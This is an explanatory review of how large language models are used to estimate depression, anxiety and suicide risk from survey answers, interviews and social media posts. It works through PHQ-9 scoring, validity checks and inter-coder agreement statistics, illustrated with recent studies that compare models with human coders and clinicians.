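# Using large language models to infer mental states from survey answers, interviews and posts: reliability, validity and privacy

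## What is being inferred, from which texts, and how?

Large language models are computer programs that learn statistical patterns from very large collections of text and can then label, score or continue new text. Psychologists, psychiatrists and software companies use them to estimate mental states from language, meaning what a person currently feels, thinks or suffers from. For example, they estimate whether the writer of a survey answer feels low, how severe a patient's depression was at the time of an interview, or whether somebody typing to a chatbot may be thinking of suicide. Most of the research concerns depression, with less on anxiety and worry. A method that works for one of these may fail for another.

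Different groups use these inferences for different purposes. Researchers score thousands of free-text answers, or estimate well-being from diaries whose writers never filled in a questionnaire. Clinic staff can extract symptoms and signs of risk from clinicians' notes, and the tutorial *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction* (2026) explains how. Companies that run drug trials depend on clinicians' ratings of patient interviews. *The MADRS Pipeline* (Fodor, Ócsai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the trial-services company Clario built to support those clinicians. It transcribes the interview, sorts the patient's words under the ten symptoms of the Montgomery–Åsberg Depression Rating Scale, estimates each symptom's severity, and flags clinicians' ratings that look doubtful. Chatbot companies watch for emergencies. In May 2026, OpenAI started an optional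 feature for users at risk of suicide (NPR, *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis*, 2026). According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm, trained staff review the case, and the company may then alert a person the user chose beforehand.

### States, symptoms, scores and diagnoses

A passing state, such as feeling low one afternoon, may be gone by evening. A symptom, such as trouble sleeping on most nights for two weeks, is more specific and usually lasts longer. A severity score adds several symptoms up into one number. A diagnosis is a clinician's judgement that the symptoms amount to a disorder and that nothing else explains them better. *Anxiety Detection on Social Media* (Huynh and Pham, 2026), summarising the standard classification, describes major depressive disorder as persistent low mood and loss of interest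 for at least two weeks, typically with changes in sleep, appetite, energy and concentration. It describes anxiety as excessive worry that the person finds hard to control. Suicidal thoughts range from a passive wish to be dead to active planning, and clinicians monitor them as a sign of risk whatever the underlying disorder.

Nobody can observe a mental state directly. Psychologists call the quantity behind a measure a construct, and *Measuring Psychological Constructs from Social Media Text* (Deng and Li, 2026) states the usual view that constructs are latent and researchers have to infer them from things they can observe, such as a tick on a form or a sentence in a post. Even a diagnosis rests on what the patient tells the clinician and how the patient behaves in the room.

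### The PHQ-9 and other stand-ins

The PHQ-9, the depression module of the Patient Health Questionnaire, is one of the most widely used indicators of depression. It is a self-report scale, meaning a fixed questionnaire that people fill in about themselves. Respondents rate how often nine problems have bothered them over the last two weeks: little interest or pleasure in doing things, low mood, sleeping badly or too much, tiredness, poor appetite or overeating, feeling like a failure, trouble concentrating, moving slowly or restlessly, and thoughts of self-harm or of being better off dead. The PHQ-8 leaves out the last item. Each answer scores 0 for "not at all", 1 for "several days", 2 for "more than half the days" or 3 for "nearly every day", so totals run from 0 to 27. Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams (2001), in *The PHQ-9*, tested the scale on 6,000 patients in 15 clinics and divided the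 totals into bands, with minimal depression up to 4, mild from 5, moderate from 10, moderately severe from 15 and severe from 20. The common screening threshold is a total of 10 or more, though some studies use 5.

The same form also supports a rule for major depression that comes closer to a diagnosis. The rule requires at least five of the nine symptoms on more than half the days, including low mood or loss of interest. Suicidal thoughts count however rarely they occur. The clinician still has to rule out physical causes, normal grief and a past manic episode. Even a perfect prediction of the total score would not always show whether a patient meets the rule. For example, a patient with six symptoms on more than half the days, including low mood, scores 12 and meets it, but a patient with only four symptoms, each nearly every day, also scores 12 and does not.

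Mental states can't be observed directly, so every study compares the model's output with a stand-in, called the reference standard. This may be a score on a self-report scale, a label that a human coder gives a text by written rules, or a clinician's diagnosis. All of these have known faults. People filling in a scale may want to look well, misremember the past fortnight or lack insight into their own condition, as *AI-Powered Early Diagnosis of Mental Health Disorders from Real-World Clinical Conversations* (2025) notes. *Natural Language Response Formats for Assessing Depression and Worry* (Gu, Kjell and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which people named "mental pain" more often than anything else as the hardest part of depression, yet the common scales have no item for it. Clinicians get tired and have biases, unstructured interviews vary in reliability, and coders have only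 the text to judge from.

When there is no scale score or clinician's assessment, researchers often use a proxy and label a post as depressed because it appeared in a depression forum. This makes it easy to build very large collections, but the label only records where the post appeared, and the writer may be a parent worried about a child.

### The texts

The most convenient text is an answer to a direct question. Gu and colleagues asked participants, "Over the last 2 weeks, have you been depressed or not?" and had them reply in several formats, including five descriptive words and at least one paragraph. The researchers told participants to write more, and in stronger terms, if they had clearly been depressed or clearly had not, and to focus on what mattered most to them. Such answers are already close to questionnaire responses, because the period matches the PHQ-9's, the topic is fixed,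 and the respondent is trying to be informative.

Interview transcripts are longer and less structured than survey answers. Researchers most readily reuse DAIC-WOZ, a public set of 189 interviews in which a hidden operator controls an animated interviewer. A typical transcript has about 2,750 tokens (words or pieces of words). In clinical trials, the interviewer follows a set guide and asks the patient about every symptom. Some recordings fall between interviews and survey answers. *DepressLLM* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses people's spoken accounts of a happy and a distressing memory, which average about 360 tokens, and daily voice recordings about stress and mood.

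People write social media posts to ask for advice, complain, joke or keep somebody company. They are not answering a question about their mood and may never mention it. Huynh and Pham use a common dataset of 54,412 posts from five Reddit forums, including ones for depression, anxiety and suicidal thoughts, in which each post's label is the name of its forum. Messages to a chatbot also serve many purposes and may not mention mood, but unlike these posts they are private and part of a conversation.

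### From words to a score

Before language models, researchers counted words. The best-known tool, LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), compares a text with fixed word lists for categories such as negative emotion and returns each category's share of the words. Suppose a respondent writes:

"I'm awake until three most nights, and I've felt low for about a month."

If "low" is on the negative list, the result is one word in fourteen, or about 7%, but the list would also count "low" in "I'm low on milk". If "low" is not on the list, the result is zero. Deng and Li credit word lists with transparency and low cost but fault exact matching because it finds little to count in short texts. *Large Language Models in Mental Health* (2026) describes how social media researchers moved on to classifiers such as logistic regression and random forests. These learn from labelled examples which features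 of a text go with which label. Language models also take context into account. They can be used in three ways, each illustrated below with the respondent's sentence and invented scores.

Gu and colleagues used a language model purely to turn text into numbers. Their model, RoBERTa-large, represents each token as 1,024 numbers that depend on the surrounding words, so "low" after "felt" gets different numbers from "low" before "on milk". Averaging over the tokens gives one list of 1,024 numbers for the whole answer, its embedding. No single number in the list has a plain meaning. The link to the questionnaire comes from a regression:

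predicted score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₀₂₄x₁₀₂₄

The x's are the embedding and the b's are weights, which the researchers estimate from people who both wrote an answer and filled in the scale. Gu and colleagues had 963 such people. With more weights than people, ordinary regression can reproduce every score it was fitted to and still be useless for the next respondent. They therefore used ridge regression, which picks the weights that make this sum as small as possible:

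Σ(actual score − predicted score)² + λΣb²

The second term penalizes large weights. The researchers chose the strength of this penalty, λ, by trying several values and testing each on answers they had held back from the fitting.

For the sleepless respondent, the formula might give a PHQ-9 total of 13, even though sleep and low mood are only two of the nine items and can contribute at most 6 points. The regression adds the remaining points because other people in the data who wrote similar things also tended to tick items such as tiredness and poor concentration. This is sensible on average, but the estimate is too high for somebody who sleeps badly, feels low and has no other complaint.

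Fine-tuning changes the language model itself. Researchers run labelled texts through it, compare each output with the correct label, and slightly adjust the model's internal weights to make that label more probable next time. With very large models, they often freeze the original weights and train a small added set, typically under 1% of the total. Moon and colleagues fine-tuned several models on four-fifths of their 3,699 transcripts, each paired with its speaker's PHQ-9 score, and tested them on the rest. Their system produces a probability for every total score from 0 to 27. The probabilities for scores of 10 or more add up to the chance of depression by the usual threshold, and the gap between that sum and the remainder serves as a measure of confidence. The sentence about lying awake might get 0.62 at or above the threshold and 0.38 below it. It would be labelled "depression", but with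 a gap of only 0.24, a cautious user would have a person review it.

Researchers can prompt a model with instructions instead of training it for the task, which leaves its weights unchanged. The researcher gives the model the answer and a codebook, which defines each label and when it applies, and the model generates a label as text. As Huynh and Pham explain, "zero-shot" prompting uses only instructions, while "few-shot" prompting adds some worked examples. Because the output is free text, it may not match any of the permitted labels; Moon and colleagues got no usable label from one model in 303 of 740 cases.

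A codebook might borrow the PHQ-9's scoring. "Most nights" fits "more than half the days", so sleep gets 2. Low mood is harder to score because "for about a month" gives a duration, while the scale measures frequency. Both 2 and 3 are defensible, and a careful codebook would include a rule for such cases. The respondent wrote nothing about the other seven symptoms. If the codebook scores unmentioned symptoms as 0, the total is either 4, which counts as minimal depression, or 5, which counts as mild.

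The same sentence can score 4 or 13 without error, because item-by-item coding scores what the respondent wrote, while the regression predicts what the respondent would have ticked. A researcher can also prompt a model for a single total from 0 to 27, as Moon and colleagues did for comparison, but the model then infers whatever the text leaves out from its general training, in a way that is hard to inspect. *Evaluating the Efficacy of AI-Based Interactive Assessments Using Large Language Models* (Jin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by asking respondents for the missing information. Its version of ChatGPT asks ten fixed questions based on a seven-item depression scale, which people answer in their own words, and matches the replies to the statements that define a score of 0, 1, 2 or 3 on each item.

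### Reliability, validity and the numbers that express them

Reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when repeated under the same conditions. Validity is how well it captures the intended construct. A model that gave every text a 7 would be perfectly reliable but not valid, because its scores would not depend on what the texts said.

Both often appear as a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. Gu and colleagues count 0.20 to 0.39 as weak, 0.40 to 0.59 as moderate, 0.60 to 0.79 as strong and above 0.80 as very strong. Correlation doesn't measure whether the scores themselves match. If a model scored everyone exactly five points too low, its scores would correlate perfectly with the PHQ-9, but it would miss everyone with a PHQ-9 score between 10 and 14 at the usual threshold of 10.

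Kroenke and colleagues found a correlation of 0.84 between patients' scores on the PHQ-9 form they filled in at the clinic and their scores on the same items over the telephone within 48 hours. The short interval matters because a person's mood may change over several weeks, which could lower the correlation even if the scale were reliable.

*Responsible Evaluation of AI for Mental Health* (Arnaout, Goel and colleagues, 2026) lists several checks of validity: agreement with other measures of the same construct, no spurious agreement with measures of different constructs, and a relation to outcomes outside the test, such as hospital admission. Established scales do not pass all of these cleanly. Among Gu and colleagues' 963 participants, a common anxiety scale, the GAD-7, correlated at 0.82 with the PHQ-9, a depression scale, and at only 0.76 with a worry questionnaire. The PHQ-9 correlated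 at 0.23 with recent sick leave for mental health reasons. A model that fails to separate depression from anxiety may simply be reproducing the overlap between the scales used as its reference standard.

What people write depends on the construct being measured, but also on the topic, the genre, the wording of the question, their background and their writing style. A model can use any of these other influences to predict the score rather well without measuring the construct. De Duro, Franchino and Stella (2026), in *Natural Language Processing Psychometrics*, regard this as the core measurement problem with text.

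When the output is a yes or a no, two proportions replace the correlation. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the test leaves alone. Kroenke and colleagues had mental health professionals interview 580 patients without knowing their PHQ-9 scores, and the results make both easy to work out:

| | Major depression | No major depression |
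|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 of 10 or more | 36 | 67 |
| PHQ-9 below 10 | 5 | 472 |
| Total | 41 | 539 |

Sensitivity is 36 out of 41, or 88%, and specificity is 472 out of 539, also 88%. Raising the threshold to 15 increases specificity to 95% but lowers sensitivity to 68%. *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* cites a later analysis that pooled 44,503 participants from many studies. With semi-structured interviews as the reference standard, that analysis put both sensitivity and specificity at 85% for a threshold of 10. At that threshold, even a model that reproduced every PHQ-9 total exactly would therefore miss about 15 in every 100 people whom such an interview identifies as depressed.

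## Do language models label mental-health text as human coders do?

When researchers have no self-reports from the writers, they usually judge a model against labels from human coders. For explicit statements, such as a mention of a diagnosis or a prescribed drug, models agree with coders almost as often as coders agree with one another. Agreement is lower for rare labels and labels that need interpretation, but coders also disagree with one another more on these. How far to trust a reported level of agreement depends on how the researchers obtained the human labels and which statistic they used.

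### The procedure, from codebook to comparison

Labelling starts with a codebook, which for depression in social media posts has to define what counts as evidence about the writer. The coding guideline in *WPG-MoE* (2026), which describes a system for detecting depression from a user's posting history, excludes ordinary complaints, jokes, lyrics, reposts, film lines and other people's experiences. Most codebooks need several drafts. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. They started with 53 codes and ended with 28, each with positive and negative examples and an explanation of why each example did or did not fit. Over three rounds, they compared their own labels with a model's and rewrote the rules where the labels differed.

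Next, at least two people code the same random sample of texts separately, without seeing the model's labels. Coders who see a proposed label may accept it when they would have chosen a different one. In *LLM Use for Mental Health* (2025), two researchers checked labels that a model had already given to 100 social media posts, and the reported agreement coefficients ranged from 0.91 to 1.00. Coders who see only the text rarely reach coefficients near these on questions of interpretation, so these figures can't replace a blind comparison.

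The researchers then calculate how well the coders agree, and afterwards settle the disputed texts by discussion, majority vote or a third coder's decision. The settled labels become the reference standard. The agreement figure has to come from the original labels because the settled ones no longer show where the coders disagreed.

Settling disagreements between human and model labels can introduce bias. Rizwan, Nabergoj and Demšar (2026), in *Population-Level Profiling of DSM-5 Depressive Symptom Language Among Twitter Users*, had one researcher code 150 tweets for nine depressive symptoms without seeing a model's labels. The same researcher then ruled on all 71 disagreements with the model, choosing the model's label in 47 cases, the original human label in 17 and a new label in 7. With only one human coder, nobody can tell whether the model's labels were more careful or the researcher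 deferred to the model. Labels settled this way would inflate that model's score in any later test, although Rizwan and colleagues used them to test a different system.

Researchers freeze the prompt, model version and settings before the final comparison. If they kept adjusting the wording until the model reproduced the human labels, agreement would be higher on those texts than on new ones. Two health studies from outside psychiatry show how to avoid this. In *The Patients' Voice in Clostridioides difficile Infection*, the researchers tuned their prompt on 60 invented patient testimonials, checked it on other invented ones they had held back, and then ran it unchanged on the real ones. *Mapping online patient reviews onto a data-informed service-experience framework* describes two separate samples of 200 hospital reviews, one for measuring agreement between coders and one for testing the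 model. Rizwan and colleagues took their 150 tweets from the samples they had used to choose their system's settings, so they call the result an internal validation, not an independent test.

### Cohen's kappa by hand

Suppose a human coder and a model have each decided whether 200 survey answers mention poor sleep:

| | Model: yes | Model: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: yes | 30 | 10 | 40 |
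| Human: no | 14 | 146 | 160 |
| Total | 44 | 156 | 200 |

They agree on 30 + 146 = 176 answers, so raw agreement is 0.88. Some of this would arise even if neither had read the answers. The human says yes to 20% of them and the model to 22%. Two coders who handed out labels at random at those rates would both say yes to 0.20 × 0.22 = 0.044 of the answers and both say no to 0.80 × 0.78 = 0.624. Expected agreement is therefore 0.668. Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible:

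κ = (0.88 − 0.668) / (1 − 0.668) = 0.212 / 0.332 = 0.64

On a common scale by Landis and Koch, kappa values from 0.41 to 0.60 are moderate, those from 0.61 to 0.80 are substantial, and anything higher is almost perfect. These names are only conventions. In *BanglishDepYT* (2026), a small language model reached a kappa of 0.61 against human labels for depressive YouTube comments in Bengali. This is "substantial" agreement, but the model disagreed with the reference label on 188 of 1,000 comments. The researchers then used it to label about 100,000 more comments.

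Agreement among the human coders on the same texts is a better benchmark than the scale. Moore and colleagues compared labels for 560 chat messages and found a kappa of 0.61 among the human coders (using Fleiss' version, which allows more than two coders) and 0.57 between the model and the human majority.

Krippendorff's alpha, the other common coefficient, starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

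In the sleep example, observed disagreement is 0.12. Pooling the human's and the model's labels gives 84 yeses out of 400, or 21%, so two labels drawn at random from the pool differ with a probability of about 2 × 0.21 × 0.79 = 0.33. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.12/0.33 = 0.64, the same as kappa. Alpha's advantage is that it works with any number of coders, with missing data, and with ordered ratings such as symptom severity.

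### Rare labels and Gwet's AC1

Now suppose the label is poor appetite, which few respondents mention. The human and the model both apply it to 2 answers, only the human applies it to 4, only the model applies it to 4, and neither applies it to 190. Raw agreement rises to 0.96. Because each applies the label to only 3% of answers, expected agreement is 0.03 × 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.97 = 0.942, and kappa falls to (0.96 − 0.942) / (1 − 0.942) = 0.31. Statisticians call this combination of high raw agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox.

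Gwet's AC1 keeps the form of kappa but estimates chance agreement as 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of yeses (Wongpakaran et al., 2013). Here q is 0.03, so chance agreement is 0.058 and AC1 is (0.96 − 0.058) / (1 − 0.058) = 0.96. That paper, *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, compares the two coefficients on diagnoses of personality disorder by pairs of clinicians. One pair agreed about dependent personality disorder in nine patients out of ten, yet kappa was 0 because one clinician never made the diagnosis. AC1 was 0.89. The paper, which Gwet co-wrote, concludes that AC1 is the better measure.

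That conclusion goes too far for finding rare symptoms, because a model can have a high AC1 without finding any cases. A model that answers no to all 200 questions about appetite misses all six cases but still agrees with the human on 194 answers (97%). Its AC1 is also 0.97, slightly higher than that of the model that found two of the six cases, while its kappa is 0.

AC1 and raw agreement are therefore useful for judging how often labels in the finished data would match a human's. Kappa and alpha are better for judging whether the model can tell answers with the symptom from answers without it, which matters if researchers want to relate the symptom to anything else. Kappa is also unstable when there are very few positive cases. If the model had caught one more of the six cases the human coder identified, kappa would have risen from 0.31 to 0.44.

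For a rare label, the most informative report gives all four counts, along with sensitivity and positive predictive value, which computer scientists call recall and precision. Sensitivity is the share of the human's yeses that the model also marks yes, and positive predictive value is the share of the model's yeses that the human confirms. Both are only 2 out of 6 in the appetite example, which shows the model's weakness on that label.

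The choice of coefficient changes how reliable a study's coding appears. For *Like a Therapist, But Not*, Aghakhani and Rezapour (2026) collected 5,126 posts from Reddit mental-health forums in which people discuss using AI for emotional support. They separately coded 100 of the posts on 13 questions, such as whether the writer trusts the AI or feels understood by it. Raw agreement ranged from 0.74 to 0.95, kappa from 0.37 to 0.60, and AC1 from 0.64 to 0.94. They describe this as "substantial to near-perfect agreement". That description fits the AC1 values on Landis and Koch's scale, but *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against using the scale for AC1 because AC1 and kappa are not comparable. The kappa values show only fair to moderate agreement. On many of the questions, "not mentioned" was the usual answer, so the coders could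 agree on most posts and still disagree on many of those that did address the question.

Aghakhani and Rezapour resolved their disagreements over these labels, then used them as the reference standard for five models. GPT-5.2 did best overall, with an average F1 of 0.70 (F1 combines positive predictive value and sensitivity into one number). Its scores ranged from 0.57 for whether the AI shared the writer's goals for recovery to 0.85 for the quality of the AI's answers. The authors then picked the better of two models for each question using the same 100 posts, so the chosen models' scores are probably a little too high.

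With very common labels, as with rare ones, coders can agree on most items and still have a low alpha. In *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), coders read chatbots' answers to questions about mental-health treatment and judged whether each answer encouraged the user to consult a professional. About three-quarters of the answers did. The coders agreed on 77% of answers, but alpha was only 0.39.

An average over many labels can hide a complete failure on one of them. *Automating Motivational Interviewing Coding in Adolescent Substance Use Prevention* compares an AI coder with two people who classified what a counsellor said. The AI did well on frequent categories, such as giving information, but it never used "complex reflection", in which a counsellor restates what the client said and adds meaning. Its kappa for that category was therefore 0, compared with 0.55 between the two people.

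If a label is so rare that a random sample would contain almost no examples, researchers can check every text that the model flags. Moore and colleagues did this for users' messages and confirmed 69 of 81 flags for suicidal thoughts and 82 of 133 for violent thoughts. This method gives the positive predictive value, which is the share of flags that are correct, but doesn't show how many messages the model missed.

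### MATCHA: an audit of Chinese social media posts

In *MATCHA*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of 1.8 million posts from the Chinese platform Weibo, covering seven conditions: depression, generalized anxiety, bipolar disorder, schizophrenia, obsessive–compulsive disorder, autism and ADHD. They found users through forums devoted to each condition, then used a language model, Qwen3, to pick out posts with explicit evidence: a stated diagnosis, prescribed medication, hospital or other treatment, or a direct disclosure. For autism and ADHD, a relative's report also counted.

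To check the model, the team took 100 posts it had flagged and 100 it had not, balanced across the seven conditions. Three researchers coded every post without seeing the model's decision, and the majority vote served as the reference standard. The published percentages and error counts give this table:

| | Majority of coders: yes | Majority of coders: no |
|---|---|---|
| Model: yes | 88 | 12 |
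| Model: no | 18 | 82 |

The model's positive predictive value is 88%, and its sensitivity is 83% (88 out of 106). Kappa between the model and the coders' majority vote is 0.70. Pairs of human coders agreed on 87.3% of posts on average, with a kappa of 0.75. The model comes close to this, but the comparison slightly favors it because a majority vote cancels out some of the individual errors that lower agreement between two coders.

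Many of the 12 false alarms were posts by carers or posts that gave general information, especially about autism. The 18 misses more often involved writers who referred to themselves only indirectly, made weak mentions of medication, or wrote about a relative with autism or ADHD.

The sensitivity of 83% depends on the make-up of the sample, in which the model had flagged half the posts. If the model flagged only one post in ten across the whole collection, and the audited posts were typical of the rest, it would flag 100 out of 1,000 posts, 88 of them correctly. Of the 900 others, 162 (18%) would contain evidence it had missed. Sensitivity would then be 88 out of 250, or 35%. The sample's mix of flagged and unflagged posts doesn't affect the positive predictive value, which is calculated from flagged posts only.

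The task was also fairly easy, since the coders and the model looked for statements about diagnosis and treatment. A post can describe despair at length without containing either. Jin and colleagues stress that the audit measures agreement with their written criterion and that their labels are not verified diagnoses.

### Ten models and 108 clinicians

Rating psychiatric interviews takes more judgement. For *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues (2026) filmed three interviews of about half an hour with a trained actor, who portrayed depression, mania and schizophrenia without a script. Raters then marked each of 100 symptoms from the AMDP system, a catalogue widely used in German-speaking psychiatry, as absent, present or "not assessable", which meant that the interview gave too little information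 to judge.

Three senior psychiatrists who train others in the system set the reference standard. They rated each video separately and then discussed it until they were unanimous, which took about three hours per video. The 108 clinicians came from three German hospitals, and most were still in specialist training. They watched one to three of the videos and had only fifteen extra minutes to fill in the form. The ten models received only a corrected transcript. The researchers wrote the prompt in advance, did not adjust it, and used the majority answer from three runs.

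The clinicians matched the experts on 68% of symptoms on average, with individual scores from 36% to 89%. The two best models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, reached 72%, and the other eight ranged from 49% to 70%. The models' prompts included the AMDP definitions, which raised the scores of the two best from 70% to 72% but lowered the average of all ten from 63% to 61%.

GPT-5.1 scored 81% on the depression interview, and the clinicians scored 79%. On mania, GPT-5.1 scored 76% and the clinicians 68%, and on schizophrenia the scores were 60% and 58%. None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for testing three interviews. The researchers chose the best model and settings using the same interviews they report scores for, and call the results exploratory upper bounds.

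An average clinician is also a modest opponent. Taken together, the clinicians did better than the model. Their most common rating differed from the experts' on 69 of the 300 ratings, which makes 77% correct, while GPT-5.1 made 84 errors. Adding up the errors over the three interviews shows where the two differ:

| Experts' rating → rating given | GPT-5.1 | Clinicians' most common rating |
|---|---|---|
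| Absent → present | 9 | 14 |
| Absent → not assessable | 28 | 3 |
| Present → absent | 5 | 6 |
| Present → not assessable | 9 | 2 |
| Not assessable → absent or present | 33 | 44 |
| Total | 84 | 69 |

The clinicians typically erred by judging a symptom when the interview did not provide enough information. GPT-5.1 often did this too, but it also marked 28 absent symptoms as not assessable, which the clinicians hardly ever did. This was partly because the model could not see the patients. Nine of the symptoms, such as motor restlessness and blunted affect (a marked reduction in emotional expression), depend on seeing the patient, and the model marked them as not assessable in 17 of 27 cases. But it also marked the remaining symptoms as not assessable more often than the clinicians did, in 19.4% of cases against 11.4%.

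Because the errors differ, the model might help to settle disagreements between clinicians. Lenz and colleagues simulated this with 2,091 pairs of clinicians, who disagreed on 35.5% of ratings. For the disputed ratings in the depression interview, a clinician picked at random from the pair matched the experts' answer 42% of the time, a specialist psychiatrist 63%, and GPT-5.1 69%. In the schizophrenia interview, specialists matched the experts more often than the model did (59% against 52%), but only three specialists had rated that video. The study used one actor and a single interview per condition, so it can't establish how models would do with real patients.

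### Do human labels deserve to be the standard?

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) argue in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* that much of the disagreement between models and human coders comes from texts and coding rules that allow more than one reasonable answer. They dispute treating every departure from the human label as the model's mistake, as all the results so far do. They studied political texts and included no clinical material.

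Three researchers took one yes-or-no labelling task from each of 14 published political science studies, such as whether a passage contains negative campaigning, and sampled 100 texts per task. They and 13 language models labelled all the texts from the same written codebooks. The researchers did not train together or discuss difficult cases, so that they would have only the instructions the models had. Agreement among the three ranged from an alpha of 0.87 for negative campaigning to −0.02, no better than chance, for emotive rhetoric. In the seven tasks on which they agreed most, their alpha averaged 0.61, and every model except the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 for agreement with them. In the other seven, the researchers averaged 0.28 and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44.

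The models' disagreements also tended to fall on the same texts as the human coders'. Nakamura and colleagues set each coder aside in turn and checked whether the other two agreed. In the tasks with better agreement, the models matched the third coder on about 89% of the texts where the other two agreed, but on only 66% of the texts where they disagreed. Five political scientists, as subject specialists, also labelled texts from two of the tasks. They agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts that the models labelled alike, but only 60% of the time on texts that the models labelled differently.

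If unclear rules cause disagreement, clearer rules should reduce it. For one task, the authors rewrote the codebook with sharper definitions and instructions for mixed cases. Alpha among the three coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models also improved, but two small models got worse. In the clinicians' study, the AMDP definitions similarly helped the strongest models and hurt several others. The authors also recruited 165 online crowd workers, who agreed with the three coders less than the models did. Reference standards based on such workers' labels therefore call for caution.

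Some texts stay ambiguous under any codebook. "I can't do this any more", at the end of a post about exams, may express exhaustion or a wish to die. Nakamura and colleagues suggest leaving such cases open and reporting a range. Let Yᵢ be 1 if text i has the label and 0 if not, and let Aᵢ be 1 if the text is ambiguous. The share of N texts with the label then lies between

(1/N) Σ (1 − Aᵢ)Yᵢ and (1/N) Σ [(1 − Aᵢ)Yᵢ + Aᵢ]

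Counting every ambiguous text as a no gives the lower bound, and counting every one as a yes gives the upper bound. If coders find 20 of 200 answers ambiguous and label 36 of the rest as hopeless, the share of hopeless answers is between 18% (36 of 200) and 28% (56 of 200).

People can't judge the ambiguity of every text in a large collection, so the method uses disagreement between several models as a stand-in and corrects it with a random sample that people review. Suppose the models disagree on 15% of all texts and on 16% of the reviewed sample, but people find only 12% of the sample ambiguous. The corrected estimate is 15 + (12 − 16) = 11%, which is also the distance between the two bounds. Other methods, which correct later statistics for labelling errors, assume that each text has one right label.

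The range of possible estimates can be wide. Nakamura and colleagues applied the method to 4,525 passages from United Nations speeches to test which countries present climate change as a security threat. They judged 24 of 200 reviewed passages ambiguous. Labeling such passages differently could reverse the direction of an estimated effect, even though the usual methods had produced estimates that looked precise.

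Studies of mental-health text give some support to their view. In *Curbside Chatbots*, the model matched the two human coders 95.5% of the time when they agreed on whether an answer recommended a treatment or advised against it. In the Weibo audit, the model's positive predictive value rose from 88% to 95.8% on posts where the three coders were unanimous.

Ambiguity does not explain all of GPT-5.1's errors. Lenz and colleagues classed a symptom as hard if more than 70% of clinicians rated it wrong, and easy if fewer than 30% did. GPT-5.1 got 30 of the hard ratings wrong, which fits the idea that the model and clinicians have difficulty with the same symptoms, but it also got 23 of the easy ones wrong. Problems in the transcript caused at least some of those 23 errors, but the interviews themselves were clear enough for most clinicians to rate correctly.

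A model can also match the agreement between people without being reliable, if that agreement is poor. An alpha of 0.28 is too low for most research, whoever does the coding, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that a trained team would probably have agreed more. People and models can also mislabel a text in the same way, so their agreement does not prove that either is right.

Mental states raise a further difficulty because a label such as "depressed" describes the writer of a post, whereas labels for political speeches, such as "negative campaigning", mostly describe the text. Whether the writer is depressed can have a definite answer even when the post could mean several things. Readers may therefore be right to call the post ambiguous and still not know how the writer feels. To find that out, researchers need evidence from outside the text, such as the writer's own report.

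### Separating ambiguity from the model's own errors

In *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) keep human labels as the standard but try to estimate how much of a model's error comes from the difficulty of the task. Their method applies to ordered labels, such as the PHQ-9's four frequencies. A model's label that is one step away from the human label is a boundary error, such as "several days" instead of "more than half the days". A label two or more steps away is a conceptual error, which does more damage to later analysis.

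To estimate the difficulty of the task, they give the model's instructions to two new people who had no part in creating the reference labels. Suppose these people make a certain type of error at rate h and the model makes it at rate m. The method then splits the model's errors as follows:

- due to the task: m × h / (h + m)
- specific to the model: the rest of m

Xu and colleagues tried this on four education tasks, including rating how far a teacher builds on a pupil's remark. They used 150 reference texts per task and had two graduate students label up to 40 of them. GPT-5 made fewer errors than the much older GPT-3.5 on every task. Nearly all of the improvement was in the model-specific part of the error, and the part due to the task changed by less than one percentage point. Better prompts had a similar effect. They conclude that neither a newer model nor a better prompt can remove the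 task-related part.

The formula itself produces much of this stability. Suppose people err on 10% of texts, and a better model reduces the model's error rate from 30% to 20%. The part due to the task falls only from 7.5% (0.30 × 0.10/0.40) to 6.7% (0.20 × 0.10/0.30), while the model-specific part falls from 22.5% to 13.3%. These results would be the same whatever caused the errors, because the formula uses only the two error rates. Nakamura and colleagues collected more direct evidence, on whether the model and the people went wrong on the same texts, but the calculation doesn't use it.

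Even without the formula, researchers can use the size of a model's errors to decide how to reduce them. When a model mostly misses by one step, Xu and colleagues recommend adding examples that mark the boundary between neighbouring labels. On the task about teachers' replies, where people also erred mostly by one step, optimizing the prompt with 200 labelled examples improved the model considerably. Larger errors call for a clearer definition of the construct. On one task where people's errors were mostly larger than one step, changing the prompt helped little. Xu and colleagues concede that their method needs reliable reference labels, which may not exist for psychological constructs.

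## Do the scores match how people say they feel?

Researchers usually compare a model's scores with a questionnaire that the writers fill in on the same day. Psychologists distinguish several kinds of validity, and a model can pass a test of one and fail a test of another. Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same construct, discriminant validity is separation from related constructs, external validity is a link with outside events such as sick leave, and predictive validity is the ability to forecast a later state. Arnaout and colleagues reviewed 135 papers on language technology for mental health and found that half reported only technical measures, such as accuracy and F1.

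### Four ways to answer one question

Most studies that go further test convergent validity, and Gu and colleagues did so with unusual care. Participants described their depression and, separately, their worry in four formats: choosing five words from a list of 31, typing five words of their own, typing five short phrases, and writing at least a paragraph. They then completed the PHQ-9 and the 20-item Center for Epidemiologic Studies Depression Scale (CES-D) for depression, the GAD-7 for anxiety, and the Penn State Worry Questionnaire. Gu and colleagues trained a ridge regression for each format and scale on data from 963 people, who took part in August 2020.

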